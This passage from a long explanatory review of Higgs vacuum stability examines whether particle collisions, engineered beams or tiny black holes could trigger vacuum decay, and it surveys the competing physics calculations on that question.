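| Global fit that includes the brief binding of top-quark pairs | 172.81 ± 0.26 | 171.53 ± 0.42 | 2.6, metastable side |
| One analysis by the CMS experiment at the LHC | 170.5 ± 0.8 | 171.53 ± 0.42 | 1.1, stable side |

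The first row overstates the case for metastability because it leaves out the uncertainty about what the simulated mass means. Zhang puts that uncertainty at about 0.5 GeV, and including it would reduce the 5.1 standard deviations to about 2.5. The last row probably understates the case because the CMS physicists left out some forces between slow top quarks. They estimated that including these forces would raise their result by about 1 GeV, almost exactly to the boundary.

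Metastability is therefore more likely than stability, but nobody has established it. Bosse, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Constraining the real singlet extension of the SM*, also conclude that present data cannot rule out a stable vacuum. Hiller and colleagues estimate that measuring the top mass to within 0.2 or 0.3 GeV would settle the question at five standard deviations if the central values don't change. A future electron-positron collider could measure the mass to better than 0.1 GeV.

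The instability scale is even less certain. Baer and Barger put the point where λ crosses zero near 10¹⁰ GeV. When Hiller and colleagues include further quantum corrections to the stored energy, it turns negative only at about 5 × 10¹¹ GeV. For a slightly lighter top quark, at 171.3 GeV, *The Rise and Fall of the Standard-Model Higgs* (2024) gives a much higher scale of 2.7 × 10¹⁵ GeV. The critical bubble's energy is proportional to the scale, so it would rise from 500 joules to about 20,000 joules at Hiller's scale and over 100 million joules at the highest one. The number of Higgs particles in the bubble would change much less, because it depends on λ.

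### Why the bubble needs a thousand particles

The number follows from the two conditions for growth: the field must be past the top of the hill, and the raised region must be wide enough. The steps below use units in which ħ and the speed of light are 1, and ignore factors of order one.

1. Suppose the field has the value h inside a region of radius r and is close to zero outside. Stretching the field between the two costs an energy of about 4πrh².
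2. If λ is negative at h, the interior releases about 4π|λ|r³h⁴.
3. The region grows if the energy released exceeds the cost, which requires |λ|r²h² to be greater than 1. The smallest radius that works is r ≈ 1/(h√|λ|).
4. A Higgs particle confined to a region of radius r has an energy of about 1/r, because confining a particle more tightly raises its momentum. Dividing the total energy of 4πrh² by 1/r gives the number of particles, N ≈ 4πr²h².
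5. Putting in the smallest radius gives N ≈ 4π/|λ|.

When |λ| is 0.01, N is about 1,250. Strumia solved the field equation numerically and found a minimum N of about 1,000. The critical bubble with the least energy contains more, about 2,300.

The field value h cancels out in the last step. Giving each particle more energy makes the bubble smaller but doesn't reduce the number of particles needed. That number is smallest when each Higgs particle has about 10⁹ GeV, a tenth of the instability scale. Particles with much less energy make a wider bubble, and more of them are needed. At 1 TeV each, the formula in step 4 requires more than 10¹⁵ particles, and Strumia's rough estimate is 10²¹.

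The waves of a thousand Higgs particles have to be in step to add up to one large field value throughout the region, so a thousand particles flying about at random would not be enough. Physicists call the in-step arrangement a coherent state. Laser light is a familiar example, in which a vast number of photons together behave like a classical wave.

### Why energy alone does not help

A coherent state has no definite number of particles. If the average is N, the chance of counting exactly n is Nⁿe^(−N)/n!. For N = 1,000 and n = 2, this is about 10⁻⁴²⁹. The probability is the same in reverse, so two particles are about as unlikely to be found in a coherent state averaging a thousand.

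This simple calculation assumes the Higgs particles exert no forces on one another. Real collisions can turn two particles into many, so the true rate could be higher. But physicists still expect it to include a factor of exp(−O(N)), meaning e raised to a negative power whose size is of the same order as N.

Mikhail Voloshin calculated the effect in the 1990s for a bubble whose wall is thin compared with its radius. Strumia repeated the calculation, which has two parts.

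- The colliding particles must first turn their energy into a small, smooth bubble. This is unlikely because a few particles and a smooth bubble are such different states.
- The small bubble must then tunnel through the remaining barrier to a size at which it can grow.

Without a collision, the chance of tunnelling is about e^(−S₀), where S₀ = 27π²σ⁴/(2ΔV³), σ is the wall's energy per unit area, and ΔV is the energy released per unit volume. Collision energy makes tunnelling easier, and at the energy of the critical bubble no tunnelling is needed. But the particles still have to form the bubble, which is unlikely, so the exponent never falls below about 0.16S₀. If S₀ were 1,000, the exponent would be at least about 160, and the chance per collision would be at most about 10⁻⁶⁹.

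Calculations in simplified models with only one dimension of space support the same conclusion. *Instanton-like transitions at high energies in (1+1) dimensional scalar models* (1994) finds that decay is exponentially suppressed unless enough particles take part at the start. With two particles, it remains suppressed however high the energy. *Semiclassical calculation of an induced decay of false vacuum* (Monin and Voloshin, 2010) derives the decay rates for one and two particles by a different method and recovers the known exponential factors.

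Demidov and Levkov (2015), in *High-energy limit of collision-induced false vacuum decay*, followed the suppression to still higher energies. It weakens as energy rises until it reaches a minimum at a threshold, then stays constant. They calculated the minimum using solutions that unfold in real time, an approach Levkov developed with Sergei Sibiryakov in 2005. Their result implies that once a builder has passed the threshold, a more powerful accelerator would not weaken the suppression further.

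The Higgs bubble has a thick wall, and calculations for thick walls suggest that collisions help even less. In *False Vacuum Decay Induced by Particle Collisions*, Kuznetsov and Tinyakov (1997) studied a field in three spatial dimensions whose energy curve resembles that of the Higgs. According to Strumia, they found that nearly all the suppression survives, at least up to the energy of the critical bubble. They left open whether the suppression might vanish at much higher energies.

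Strumia made his own estimate for the Higgs field by fixing the shape of the bubble and letting only its height vary. In this approximation, collisions don't reduce the exponent, because making the initial bubble becomes harder by exactly as much as tunnelling becomes easier. He acknowledges such a simple shape cannot capture the full problem.

He also argues that spontaneous decay mostly involves field values far above the instability scale, where λ is more negative. A collision near the instability scale can assist only the much rarer decays that happen there. His formula implies that if collisions reduced the exponent by a tenth, collision-assisted decay would become more common than spontaneous decay only at about 5 × 10¹⁵ GeV.

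No one has done the complete calculation for the Standard Model. Several methods agree that the suppression exists, but its exact size at very high energies is less certain.

### The claim that production explodes

Some physicists have argued that the suppression disappears when a collision makes enough Higgs particles. To calculate a rate, physicists add up the ways particles can split and recombine. The number of ways to make N Higgs particles grows roughly as N! (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), while each extra particle contributes a factor of about λ/4π, so the rate is roughly (Nλ/4π)^N. This is tiny at first but grows without limit once N exceeds 4π/λ, which is also the number of particles needed for a bubble.

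Khoze and Spannowsky (2017), in *Higgsplosion*, argued that this growth is real and begins somewhere between 25 and 1,000 TeV, enough energy to make between 200 and 8,000 Higgs particles at rest. They also proposed a related effect that would stop the rate from growing indefinitely. Higgs particles at rest would be far too few and too slow to make a critical bubble. But Strumia points out that if the same growth applied to very fast Higgs particles, collisions could produce bubbles easily.

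The claim's weakness is that the approximation breaks down just where the rate becomes large. In *Problems with Higgsplosion* (2018), Belyaev, Bezrukov and colleagues replied that the formula has limited applicability and conflicts with unitarity, the requirement that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one. Even *Multiparticle production in the large lambda n limit* (2017), which derives the rate for Higgs particles nearly at rest, cautions that the formula is not the full physical rate.

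Strumia illustrates the mistake with a toy model in which the field is a single number instead of varying through space. The quantum calculation then reduces to one ordinary integral. Expanding the integral in powers of λ produces the same N! growth, but the integral's exact value remains exponentially suppressed. With many particles, the field values that contribute most to the integral are far from zero, so an expansion around zero gives the wrong answer.

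The toy model does not settle what happens at N ≈ 4π/λ in three-dimensional space. Strumia cites a 2023 calculation by Demidov, Farkhtdinov and Levkov as the first to cover that case. They found an exponentially small rate. Their theory contains only a self-interacting field, but the supposed explosion comes from that part of the Standard Model. Higgsplosion therefore looks like a failure of the approximation rather than a real way to make bubbles.

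### Comparing the suppression with the number of collisions

Strumia caps the number of natural collisions near the instability scale at e¹⁶⁰, or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. This is close to the product of his largest clustering factor, 10⁵⁹, and the 10¹⁰ collisions expected if cosmic rays were spread evenly. He estimates the suppression at around e^(−1,000), or 10⁻⁴³⁴. Even with that many collisions, the expected number of decays caused by cosmic rays would be about 10⁻³⁶⁵. Zhang gives an exponent of about 2,600 for |λ| = 0.01, which would make that number even smaller.

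If the thin-wall result applied to the Higgs, an exponent of 1,000 would fall to 160, and the ceiling of e¹⁶⁰ collisions would produce about one expected decay. But that ceiling depends on a clustering factor that would require far more energy than the sources have. With the more credible factor of 10²⁰, the number of collisions is 10³⁰, or e⁶⁹. The full reduction in the exponent also requires collisions at the energy of the critical bubble, about 3 × 10¹² GeV, which natural collisions have probably never reached.

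The same comparison applies to machines. If the Sun's entire output went into pairs of particles at 500 joules per pair, it could supply about 8 × 10²³ pairs a second. Over the five billion years the Sun has left, that is about 10⁴¹ pairs, or e⁹⁵. A machine at each of 10¹¹ stars would bring the total to about e¹²⁰. Even if every pair met head-on, an exponent of 1,000 would leave almost no chance of a decay. Such machines would exceed nature's record in both energy and number, but they would almost certainly not trigger Higgs decay if the theory is right and they collided only two particles at a time.

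### Why nature has not collided a thousand particles

Cosmic rays provide almost no evidence about collisions of many particles. To join a collision, another ray must pass within about one quantum wavelength of the others at the same moment. At 10¹⁰ GeV that wavelength is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ metres. Even if rays were packed 10⁶⁰ times as densely as in open space, a cube of that width would contain about 10⁻³⁸ of them on average. Each extra ray therefore multiplies the number of collisions by about 10⁻³⁸. Strumia's formula gives a factor of about 10⁻⁴⁵.

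If two-ray collisions were as common as his upper limit allows, some three-ray collisions could have happened, but four-ray collisions would already be unlikely. With the more credible crowding, even three-ray collisions would probably never have occurred. The expected number of thousand-ray collisions is below 10⁻³⁷⁰⁰⁰ even in the most crowded case, so correcting any plausible error in the estimated density of rays would still leave them far too unlikely to have happened.

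If the early universe was hot enough, many energetic particles were within a wavelength of one another everywhere, but the heat also raised the barrier to decay. There may therefore have been a natural test of many particles close together in hot conditions, but there has been none of a thousand synchronized particles arriving through cold, empty space.

### Dense matter and fireballs

*Destroying the universe* explains that a lump of extremely dense matter would hold the Higgs field down rather than help a builder disturb it. Particles get their mass from the field, so strengthening it makes the matter heavier, which takes energy. The densities involved are also far out of reach. For a barrier at 10¹⁰ GeV, an energy density equal to the barrier's height is more than 10³⁸ times that in the core of a neutron star.

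Colliding many ordinary beams at one point has a similar problem. Protons and most other particles would produce a fireball containing every kind of known particle, and its heat would raise the barrier to vacuum decay, as in a very hot early universe. Making the fireball hotter would not help, because the barrier would rise in proportion to the energy available to cross it.

Disordered energy, or heat, protects the vacuum, so a collision is not dangerous simply because it involves many particles. To destabilize the vacuum, a builder would need to raise the Higgs field without creating too much heat.

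### Beams of polarized electrons

Strumia's 2023 paper proposed one way to do this, a converging wave of Higgs particles. His 2026 update adds a second, which starts with right-handed electrons (those whose spins point along their direction of motion) instead of Higgs particles. These electrons carry hypercharge, a property related to electric charge, and the Higgs field responds to it. Their direct interaction with the Higgs field is so weak that nearly all of them should stay right-handed, and Strumia estimates that only a few percent would scatter off one another while crossing the centre.

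1. Four or more beams send a steady stream of electrons through a tiny central region. Together, the electrons produce an extremely strong hypercharge field.
2. The field creates pairs of Higgs particles and their antiparticles out of empty space. The centre attracts one member of each pair and repels the other, which escapes.
3. The trapped particles collect in the same state, and their presence speeds up the creation of more, as in a laser. The result is a coherent Higgs field that grows exponentially.

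Other effects work against this growth. The hypercharge field also creates quarks and other fermions, which weaken the field, and trapped top quarks make the Higgs particles heavier. But only one fermion of each kind can occupy a given state, which limits these effects.

Strumia simulated the process for different strengths of the hypercharge field. In one run, the Higgs field grew and then levelled off harmlessly. In another, with a field about 10 percent stronger, a bubble formed after about 10⁻³⁰ seconds and expanded. The second run needed about 20 million electrons of 5 × 10¹⁰ GeV each. Their total energy was about 1.6 × 10⁸ joules, or 45 kilowatt-hours, which is less than many electric car batteries store.

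A star-powered civilization would easily have enough energy. It could also build the accelerators, each of which would be about 500,000 kilometres long at the strongest laser-plasma fields. The difficulty is aiming the electrons, which must pass through a region about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ metres in radius, roughly three million times smaller than the changes in length that LIGO has measured. They must also arrive packed almost as densely as quantum mechanics allows.

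The calculation is also unfinished. Strumia chose favourable conditions, left out some possible effects and found that changes of order one determine whether a bubble forms. He says a full computation is needed to establish whether the method could work. If it does, the orderly Higgs state would be easier to prepare than physicists had thought, because a builder would not have to make and steer each Higgs particle separately.

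### A converging Higgs wave

In Strumia's simulations of the original proposal, a spherical wave of about a thousand Higgs particles converges on a point. This makes a bubble that dissolves if the wave is slightly weaker and grows if it is slightly stronger. Because the wave already contains enough particles in step, it avoids the exponential suppression.

Making the wave would be extremely hard, partly because Higgs particles decay quickly. Even at 10⁹ GeV, where relativity slows their decay, they travel only about 0.37 micrometres on average, so the builder would have to create them closer to the target than that. Strumia imagines producing them with many muon colliders around the target, each tuned to the energy at which a muon and an antimuon merge into a single Higgs particle.

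Muons rarely merge in this way. Even with beams as tightly focused as quantum mechanics allows, fewer than one crossing in 100 million would produce a Higgs particle. Making a thousand Higgs particles at once would take more than 10¹¹ colliders. If the collision points were spread over the surface of a sphere 0.37 micrometres in radius, the points would be about 3.5 × 10⁻¹² metres apart, a small fraction of an atom's width.

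According to *Destroying the universe*, the shape of the wave is an even greater obstacle. Each Higgs particle in the wave must be spread over the whole sphere and moving inward from every side at once. An ordinary collision makes a particle in one place with one direction, which is a poor match for that state. Using more collisions to compensate would fill the region with debris and heat. The alternative is to spread each muon and antimuon over the sphere beforehand, with their positions and phases matched everywhere, and to do this for about a thousand successful pairs at once. No known law of physics forbids this, but nobody has proposed a way to do it.

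A civilization might be tempted to try because the bubble would release energy. Strumia speculates that intense beams pressing on its surface might briefly hold it back. In one of his examples, a bubble about 10⁻¹⁶ metres in radius releases up to 10²⁸ joules, as much as the Sun emits in about 26 seconds. Almost immediately, however, holding the bubble back would take more energy than it had released. He also suggests closing the bubble and using a small black hole left behind as an energy source, but stresses that no one has shown how to control the bubble.

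### If there are unknown fields

New particles could remove the Higgs instability. Bosse and colleagues added one simple field that interacts with the Higgs, which raises λ at high energies. With a moderate interaction strength, the vacuum becomes stable by a margin of five standard deviations in the measured inputs. Hiller and colleagues found many other extensions of this kind that keep the vacuum stable up to the Planck energy.

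Other particles would make the vacuum less stable. *Higgs near-criticality at future colliders* (2025) discusses proposals in which new fermions lower the instability scale, possibly so far that the vacuum's expected lifetime would be shorter than its present age. A lower scale reduces the energy of the critical bubble. At a scale of 10⁶ GeV, Strumia's formula gives only 0.05 joules, which colliding cosmic rays have exceeded many times. The number of particles required would still depend on λ, so a lower scale would not by itself make two-particle collisions dangerous.

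Unknown fields could also have lower-energy states of their own. Baer and Barger note that the simplest supersymmetric theory, which gives every known particle a heavier partner, lacks the usual Higgs instability. But for some values of its parameters, the fields of the new particles can settle into other low-energy states.

The universe's survival limits how easily an unknown field could decay. Our past light cone contains about e⁴⁷⁵ regions of space and time in which a bubble near 10¹⁰ GeV could have formed. If the vacuum has survived in all of them, the exponent for spontaneous decay is probably at least about 475. For a field with the same kind of energy curve as the Higgs, the exponent is about twice the number of particles in the bubble, so the bubble must contain more than about 200 particles.

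This guarantees much less safety than the Higgs calculation does. If the unknown field had a thin-walled bubble, collisions at the right energy could reduce an exponent of 475 to about 76, or one chance in 10³³ per collision. On the more credible estimate of crowding, nature would not have made enough collisions to reveal the danger. A machine with the Sun's output and perfect aim could make 10³³ collisions of 500 joules in about 40 years. This is the worst case consistent with survival, and it also requires the colliding particles to interact with the unknown field. Still, the argument that two-particle collisions are safe, though convincing for the Higgs field, does not automatically extend to undiscovered fields.

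Gravity might be another exception. Strumia points out that collisions above the Planck energy can form black holes without exponential suppression, even though a black hole, like a bubble, is a state of many particles.

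## Collisions near the Planck energy and the black holes they might make

Two particles that collide well above the Planck energy should form a black hole, without the exponential suppression that protects the Higgs vacuum. The hole would be a minor hazard. It should evaporate almost at once, and even a stable hole with the Planck mass, moving through the Earth at 11 kilometres a second, would take very roughly 10¹⁷ years to swallow one proton or neutron. The serious concern is that such a small, hot hole might start vacuum decay before it evaporated. Recent calculations suggest that it could not, but nobody has completed one for the Higgs field, and astronomers have no confirmed natural example of such a hole to check them against.

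### How two particles make a black hole

General relativity predicts that an amount of energy E collapses into a black hole if it fits inside a sphere of radius

R = 2GE/c⁴.

This radius grows with energy, while a particle's quantum wavelength, ħc/E, shrinks. At the LHC's energy the wavelength is about 4 × 10²⁹ times the radius, so the particles are far too spread out to collapse. The two lengths become equal near the Planck energy, where both are around 2 × 10⁻³⁵ metres.

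*A Model for High Energy Scattering in Quantum Gravity*, by Banks and Fischler, and *High Energy Colliders as Black Hole Factories*, by Giddings and Thomas, describe what should happen at higher energies.

1. Each particle moves so fast that its gravitational field flattens into a thin sheet, a kind of shock wave, at right angles to its path.
2. If the particles' paths pass within about R of each other, a horizon forms around both. This should happen before either particle can affect the other.
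3. Nothing inside the horizon can influence the outside, so however violent the collision is, the result is a black hole with a mass of about √s.
4. The hole loses its irregularities as gravitational and other waves, then evaporates through Hawking radiation.

The cross section for making a hole is therefore about πR². At the Planck energy this is 3.3 × 10⁻⁶⁵ square centimetres, the figure Lacki uses for Planck-scale reactions. The formula leaves out factors of order one. The review *Black hole and brane production in TeV gravity* notes that physicists are unsure how much of the collision energy the hole captures, and that one simple argument would make the cross section up to about four times as large.

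R grows with energy, so the cross section grows as E², while the cross section for other violent collisions falls. At ten times the Planck energy, it would be a hundred times larger than at the Planck energy. By Lacki's method, making one hole with proton beams would then take about a tenth as much total energy. Giddings and Thomas point out that the horizon would hide what the particles did at shorter distances, so a more powerful machine would mostly make larger holes and not reveal finer detail.

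### Why larger holes are easier to predict

A black hole with entropy S has about e^S possible internal states. Giddings and Thomas use entropy to judge whether the standard theory of black holes applies. The relative size of random fluctuations is about 1/√S, so the theory should be reliable only when √S is much greater than one. The values in the table come from the standard formulas and assume that the hole captures all the collision energy.

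| √s, in Planck energies | Radius (metres) | Temperature (GeV) | Entropy | Fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻³⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 13 | 28% |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻³⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1,300 | 3% |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻³³ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 130,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻³² | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁷ | 0.03% |

Larger holes are cooler and curve space more gently, so physicists can describe them without a full quantum theory of gravity. The first row is the least reliable because the formulas may fail at the Planck energy, where Giddings and Thomas say there is "no control over quantum gravity effects."

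The outcome of a collision near the Planck energy depends on the theory. *Black holes production in self-complete quantum gravity* (2012) assumes that nature has a shortest possible length. In that model, the cross section follows πR² well above a threshold energy and falls exponentially below it. String theory, which treats particles as vibrating strings, can have several thresholds. When strings interact weakly, Banks and Fischler expect a complicated series of processes, and simple black holes only at much higher energies. In one version of the theory, their formulas imply that simple black holes begin to appear at roughly 50 times the Planck energy if the strings' interaction strength is 0.1.

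Theory therefore gives the least guidance to a builder who aims for exactly the Planck energy. The outcome should be more predictable at a hundred times that energy, although no experiment has tested the prediction.

### Why exponential suppression does not apply

A black hole made at ten times the Planck energy has an entropy of about 1,300, so it corresponds to roughly a thousand particles, as a growing Higgs bubble does. Two colliding particles are extremely unlikely to produce any particular one of the hole's internal states. But any of about e^1,300 states will do, and Strumia explains that this number compensates for the small chance of reaching each one. Nothing similar compensates in the case of a Higgs bubble, because its particles must be in step and very few arrangements qualify.

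Banks and Fischler compare forming a black hole from two particles to hitting a large object that already exists. The energy spreads among the object's many parts and is very unlikely to gather again into two particles. By their formula, the chance that a hole of ten Planck masses decays back into the original pair contains a factor of about e^(−2,500), even though the pair forms the hole easily.

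Mikhail Voloshin, who had calculated the suppression for vacuum bubbles, disagreed. *Classical Black Hole Production in High-Energy Collisions* cites two of his papers arguing that collisions rarely make large black holes. The horizon argument is a strong reply because it applies classical gravity where quantum corrections should be small.

### The case that tiny holes destroy the vacuum

Ruth Gregory, Ian Moss and Benjamin Withers argued in 2014 that a small black hole could help trigger vacuum decay, much as a speck of dust helps a bubble form in a fizzy drink. *Higgs Vacuum Decay from Particle Collisions?* (Cuspinera, Gregory and colleagues, 2018) summarises the method, in which the original hole turns into a slightly smaller one surrounded by a bubble. The probability of this is about e^(−B), where B is proportional to the reduction in the horizon's area.

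For a small change, B is the bubble's energy divided by the hole's temperature. The critical Higgs bubble has an energy of about 3 × 10¹² GeV in empty space. A one-kilogram hole has a temperature of about 10¹⁰ GeV, so B is roughly 300. For a 3.5-gram hole, B is about one and the suppression is gone. A hole made at the Planck energy would weigh 0.00002 grams and be even hotter.

Burda, Gregory and Moss (2016), in *The fate of the Higgs vacuum*, applied the method to the Higgs field and found that the vacuum decays quickly under a wide range of assumptions about the field's energy curve. They concluded that a single primordial black hole (one left over from the early universe) anywhere in the observable universe would have destroyed a metastable Higgs vacuum. Since the vacuum has survived, Gregory and Moss (2016), in *The Fate of the Higgs Vacuum*, infer that either no such holes existed or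 undiscovered physics stabilizes the vacuum.

If the Higgs vacuum is metastable and small black holes can trigger its decay, a Planck-energy collider could be catastrophic on the first collision that makes a black hole. The builder would not need a thousand synchronized Higgs particles to start the decay.

### The assumption behind the dispute

Gregory and her colleagues used a technique that treats time as an imaginary number, which works when the hole's surroundings are not changing. A radiating hole stays the same only if it absorbs as much heat as it emits, so the calculation describes a hole in a bath of radiation that fills all of space and has the same temperature as the hole. Physicists call this the Hartle-Hawking state.

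A real small black hole radiates into much colder surroundings, so heat flows only outward and weakens with distance. This is the Unruh state. Peter Arnold recognised in 1990 that the technique does not cover this state, and wrote that he did not know how to handle it.

Strumia (2022), in *Black holes don't source fast Higgs vacuum decay*, raises a second objection that applies even inside a heat bath. The heat raises the barrier, as it would have in a hot early universe. The energy of the bubble therefore rises in proportion to the hole's temperature, and the ratio of the two never falls to zero. He estimates that this ratio, which is the exponent suppressing decay, stays at around 600 if |λ| is 0.01, and that it only has to exceed about 50 for one evaporating hole to be safe.

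Strumia's case is less secure for a hole in empty space, where he gives two estimates of the exponent. For |λ| of 0.01, the rougher formula gives about 12, which would not be enough, while the more detailed one gives about 3,000. The rougher formula omits numerical factors that could raise its estimate considerably, but the gap between the two shows how much the result depends on factors he did not calculate exactly.

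Andrey Shkerin and Sergey Sibiryakov developed a method for the Unruh state and tested it in a model with one dimension of space. *False vacuum decay catalyzed by black hole in a heat bath* (2026) reports their main finding that decay in the Unruh state can remain exponentially suppressed at every temperature, unlike decay in the Hartle-Hawking state. This supported Strumia's conclusion, but radiation in one dimension does not thin out as it does in three.

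### The newest calculations

In *False vacuum decay around black holes*, Gazizov, Gorbunov and Levkov (2026) did the calculation in three dimensions of space. They used a single field with a simple energy curve that, like the Higgs field's, has a shallow valley and a much deeper region beyond a hill. They solved the field equation numerically for black holes of many sizes. The exponents below are multiples of 1/g², where g is a small number that measures the strength of the field's self-interaction.

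| Situation | Exponent, in units of 1/g² |
|---|---|
| No black hole | 91 |
| Hole in empty space, most dangerous size | 48 |
| Hole in empty space, as its size approaches zero | between 52 and 65 |
| Hole in a bath at its own temperature, as its size approaches zero | approaches 0 |

The last two rows show the disagreement, which is whether a tiny hole in this model sits in a heat bath that removes the suppression entirely or lacks one, so that most of the suppression remains. Gazizov and colleagues explain that the radiation around a lone hole weakens too quickly with distance to lift the field over a region large enough for a growing bubble. Gorbunov and Levkov had themselves co-written a 2017 paper warning of a black-hole threat to the Higgs vacuum.

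A single black hole can still increase the rate enormously, because it nearly halves the exponent. If the exponent for the Higgs field shrank in the same proportion, Zhang's value of 2,600 would fall to about 1,400, still far above 50. This comparison is only a guide, because the model leaves out the Higgs field's actual energy curve and the other particles that interact with the field.

In *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay*, Geller and Telem (2026) reach the same conclusion by a different method, which follows a thin-walled bubble as it leaves the black hole.

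1. The hole emits the bubble much as it emits particles, with a chance of about e^(−E/T) for energy E and temperature T. A small, hot hole can easily produce one with a great deal of energy.
2. The fast-moving wall cannot keep its shape as it expands, so it radiates waves of its own field and quickly slows down.
3. The energy left has a maximum proportional to the cube of the hole's radius. For very small holes, this is far below what the bubble needs to keep growing.
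4. The bubble then has to tunnel through nearly the whole barrier, as if the hole were not there.

The most dangerous black hole is fairly hot but large enough for its bubbles to keep sufficient energy. If the bubble's wall is a thousandth as thick as the critical bubble's radius, Geller and Telem's formula reduces the exponent to no less than a quarter of its value in empty space. Their calculation assumes perfectly spherical bubbles with thin walls, so it does not directly describe the thick-walled Higgs bubble. It also ignores the bubble's own gravity.

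Rossi (2025), in *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse*, also finds only a modest effect for holes that form by collapse. In Rossi's calculation, the exponent is lowest at a certain mass and returns to its ordinary value as the mass approaches zero, whereas Gazizov and colleagues find that some of the reduction persists in very small holes. All three calculations still rule out the rapid decay that the heat-bath method predicts.

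Counting particles supports the same conclusion. Giddings and Thomas expect a black hole to evaporate into a number of particles comparable to its entropy. A hole made at the Planck energy would emit about a dozen particles, and one made at ten times that energy would emit about a thousand. These particles would be of many kinds and incoherent, whereas a growing Higgs bubble requires about a thousand coherent Higgs particles.

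The evidence now favours slow decay for the Higgs field, but it does not cover every field that might exist. Strumia cautions that evaporating black holes could trigger decay in heavy fields whose barriers lie at the Planck scale, if heat raises those barriers less than it raises the Higgs field's. In some theories heat lowers the barrier, so decay could be fast. A Planck-energy collision would make holes hot enough to disturb such fields, which no ordinary collider could reach.

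### Primordial black holes as evidence

Dense regions of the early universe might have collapsed into primordial black holes much lighter than a star. Those lighter than about 10¹⁵ grams (a billion tonnes) would have evaporated by now. A black hole heats up as it loses mass, so in its last instants it would pass through the same masses and temperatures as the holes a Planck-energy collider might make. Evaporating primordial holes would therefore be a natural test of whether the collider's holes can destroy the vacuum.

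Nobody has confirmed that any black holes below 10¹⁵ grams existed. Moss and Gregory (2018), in *Higgs Cosmology and Dark Matter*, argue that if the Higgs vacuum is metastable, its survival means that our past light cone cannot contain even one such hole. Their conclusion requires vacuum decay to be fast. If it is slow, many of these holes could have evaporated without triggering decay, and the vacuum's survival does not constrain how many there were.

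A confirmed sighting would change this. As with a sighting of a distant collider, continued survival after a hole's final flash would count as one safe trial. One trial puts almost no limit on the chance of disaster. By the rule of 3/n, it would take about 3,000 evaporated holes to show that the chance was below one in a thousand per evaporation. Even then, the evidence would cover only the evaporations, not the collisions that made the holes.

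### Cosmic rays and extra dimensions

In ordinary gravity, cosmic rays cannot make black holes, since their most energetic collisions reach about 10¹¹ GeV, a hundred-millionth of the Planck energy. Extra dimensions of space could make the true Planck energy low enough for these collisions to reach. If it were 10⁹ GeV, cosmic rays spread evenly through space would have made about 10¹⁶ collisions at or above that energy in our past light cone.

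In 2018, Mack and McNees used this possibility to argue against such dimensions. If our vacuum is metastable and tiny black holes would quickly destroy it, our existence implies that cosmic rays have not made any, so the true Planck energy must be too high for them to reach. This lower limit on the Planck energy cannot exceed the energies of the collisions it relies on, which reach around 10¹¹ GeV.

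The argument assumes fast decay, which the newer calculations contradict. Cuspinera and colleagues had supported fast decay with a model that has one extra dimension. They found that a hole of a given mass is less dangerous than it would be in ordinary space, but that collisions can make lighter holes, which still destroy the vacuum before they evaporate. In their model this could happen in cosmic-ray collisions, though not at existing colliders. But they used the same static method as the earlier papers, so the doubts about the heat bath apply to their result too.

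*Higgs boson cosmology* (Moss, 2015) is more reassuring. Cosmic rays have collided many times at energies above the LHC's without triggering vacuum decay, so any tiny black holes the LHC could make should not trigger it either. The argument holds whether decay around black holes is fast or slow.

Whether cosmic rays can test the safety of a Planck-energy collider depends on the true Planck energy. If it is well below 10¹¹ GeV, cosmic rays have already produced such collisions and the vacuum has survived them, but if it is the usual 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, they provide no test. Extra dimensions could lower the Planck energy, but physicists have found no evidence of them, so a builder could not rely on the lower value.

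### Spinning black holes as colliders

A large spinning black hole might act as a natural collider. In 2009 Máximo Bañados, Joseph Silk and Stephen West calculated that two particles falling towards a black hole with the greatest possible spin could collide just outside its horizon with no upper limit on √s. One particle needs exactly the right angular momentum to linger near the horizon, and the other strikes it at almost the speed of light. Lacki mentions the idea as a possible route to the Planck energy but notes that physicists dispute whether such collisions happen.

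The energy is unlimited only at exactly the maximum spin. For two particles of mass m that fall from rest far away, the equations of motion near a fast-spinning hole give a greatest collision energy of about

√s ≈ 4mc²/(1 − a)^(1/4),

where a is the spin as a fraction of the maximum. The table gives the result for protons.

| √s | How close the spin must be to the maximum, 1 − a |
|---|---|
| 18 GeV | 0.002 |
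| 13,600 GeV (LHC) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10¹¹ GeV (cosmic rays in space) | 2 × 10⁻⁴² |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV (Planck energy) | 10⁻⁷⁴ |

In standard models, infalling gas can spin a black hole up to only about 0.998 of the maximum spin, the value in the first row. Protons accelerated by such a hole would collide with less than 1/700 of the LHC's collision energy.

Emanuele Berti and colleagues raised this limit on spin as an objection in 2009. They also argued that the particles would need improbably precise starting conditions and would disturb the hole. The disturbance alone seems to rule out reaching the Planck energy. A single ordinary proton falling into a hole of a billion solar masses changes the hole's spin by around 10⁻⁶⁶ of the maximum, about a hundred million times the permitted error.

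Andrew Mummery and Silk returned to the idea in 2025 with a more natural arrangement, in which particles falling from far away hit gas plunging from a disc that orbits against the hole's spin. They estimate collision energies of tens to hundreds of TeV if the hole spins at very nearly the maximum rate. That would match or exceed the LHC, but the most energetic cosmic ray on record may already have reached 775 TeV by striking a stationary proton. Such black holes could add to the number of collisions at energies cosmic rays already reach, but they would not test what happens at the Planck energy.

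### Relics of the early universe

Lacki describes one other way nature might produce particles with the Planck energy. Very heavy particles, or defects in space such as cosmic strings, might have survived from the early universe and released their energy when they decayed. Nobody knows whether they exist, and observations already limit how many there could be. If a particle with the Planck energy hit a proton at rest, the collision energy would be only about 5 × 10⁹ GeV, less than two ordinary cosmic rays can reach head-on. But the decay itself would concentrate the full Planck energy at one point, so a confirmed decay would be the closest known natural equivalent to a Planck-energy collision.

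## Expert estimates: could advanced technology trigger vacuum decay?

Nobody can calculate the chance that technology could trigger vacuum decay, because it depends on undiscovered fields and on machines that nobody has designed. Two published estimates rely on judgement instead. In a 2025 survey, 20 physicists gave an average of 18.8 percent, assuming that the vacuum is metastable, although their individual answers imply at least 25 percent. *Destroying the universe*, a July 2026 essay, gives about 25 percent without that assumption. Both estimates allow for technology far beyond what a single star could power.

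### The 2025 survey

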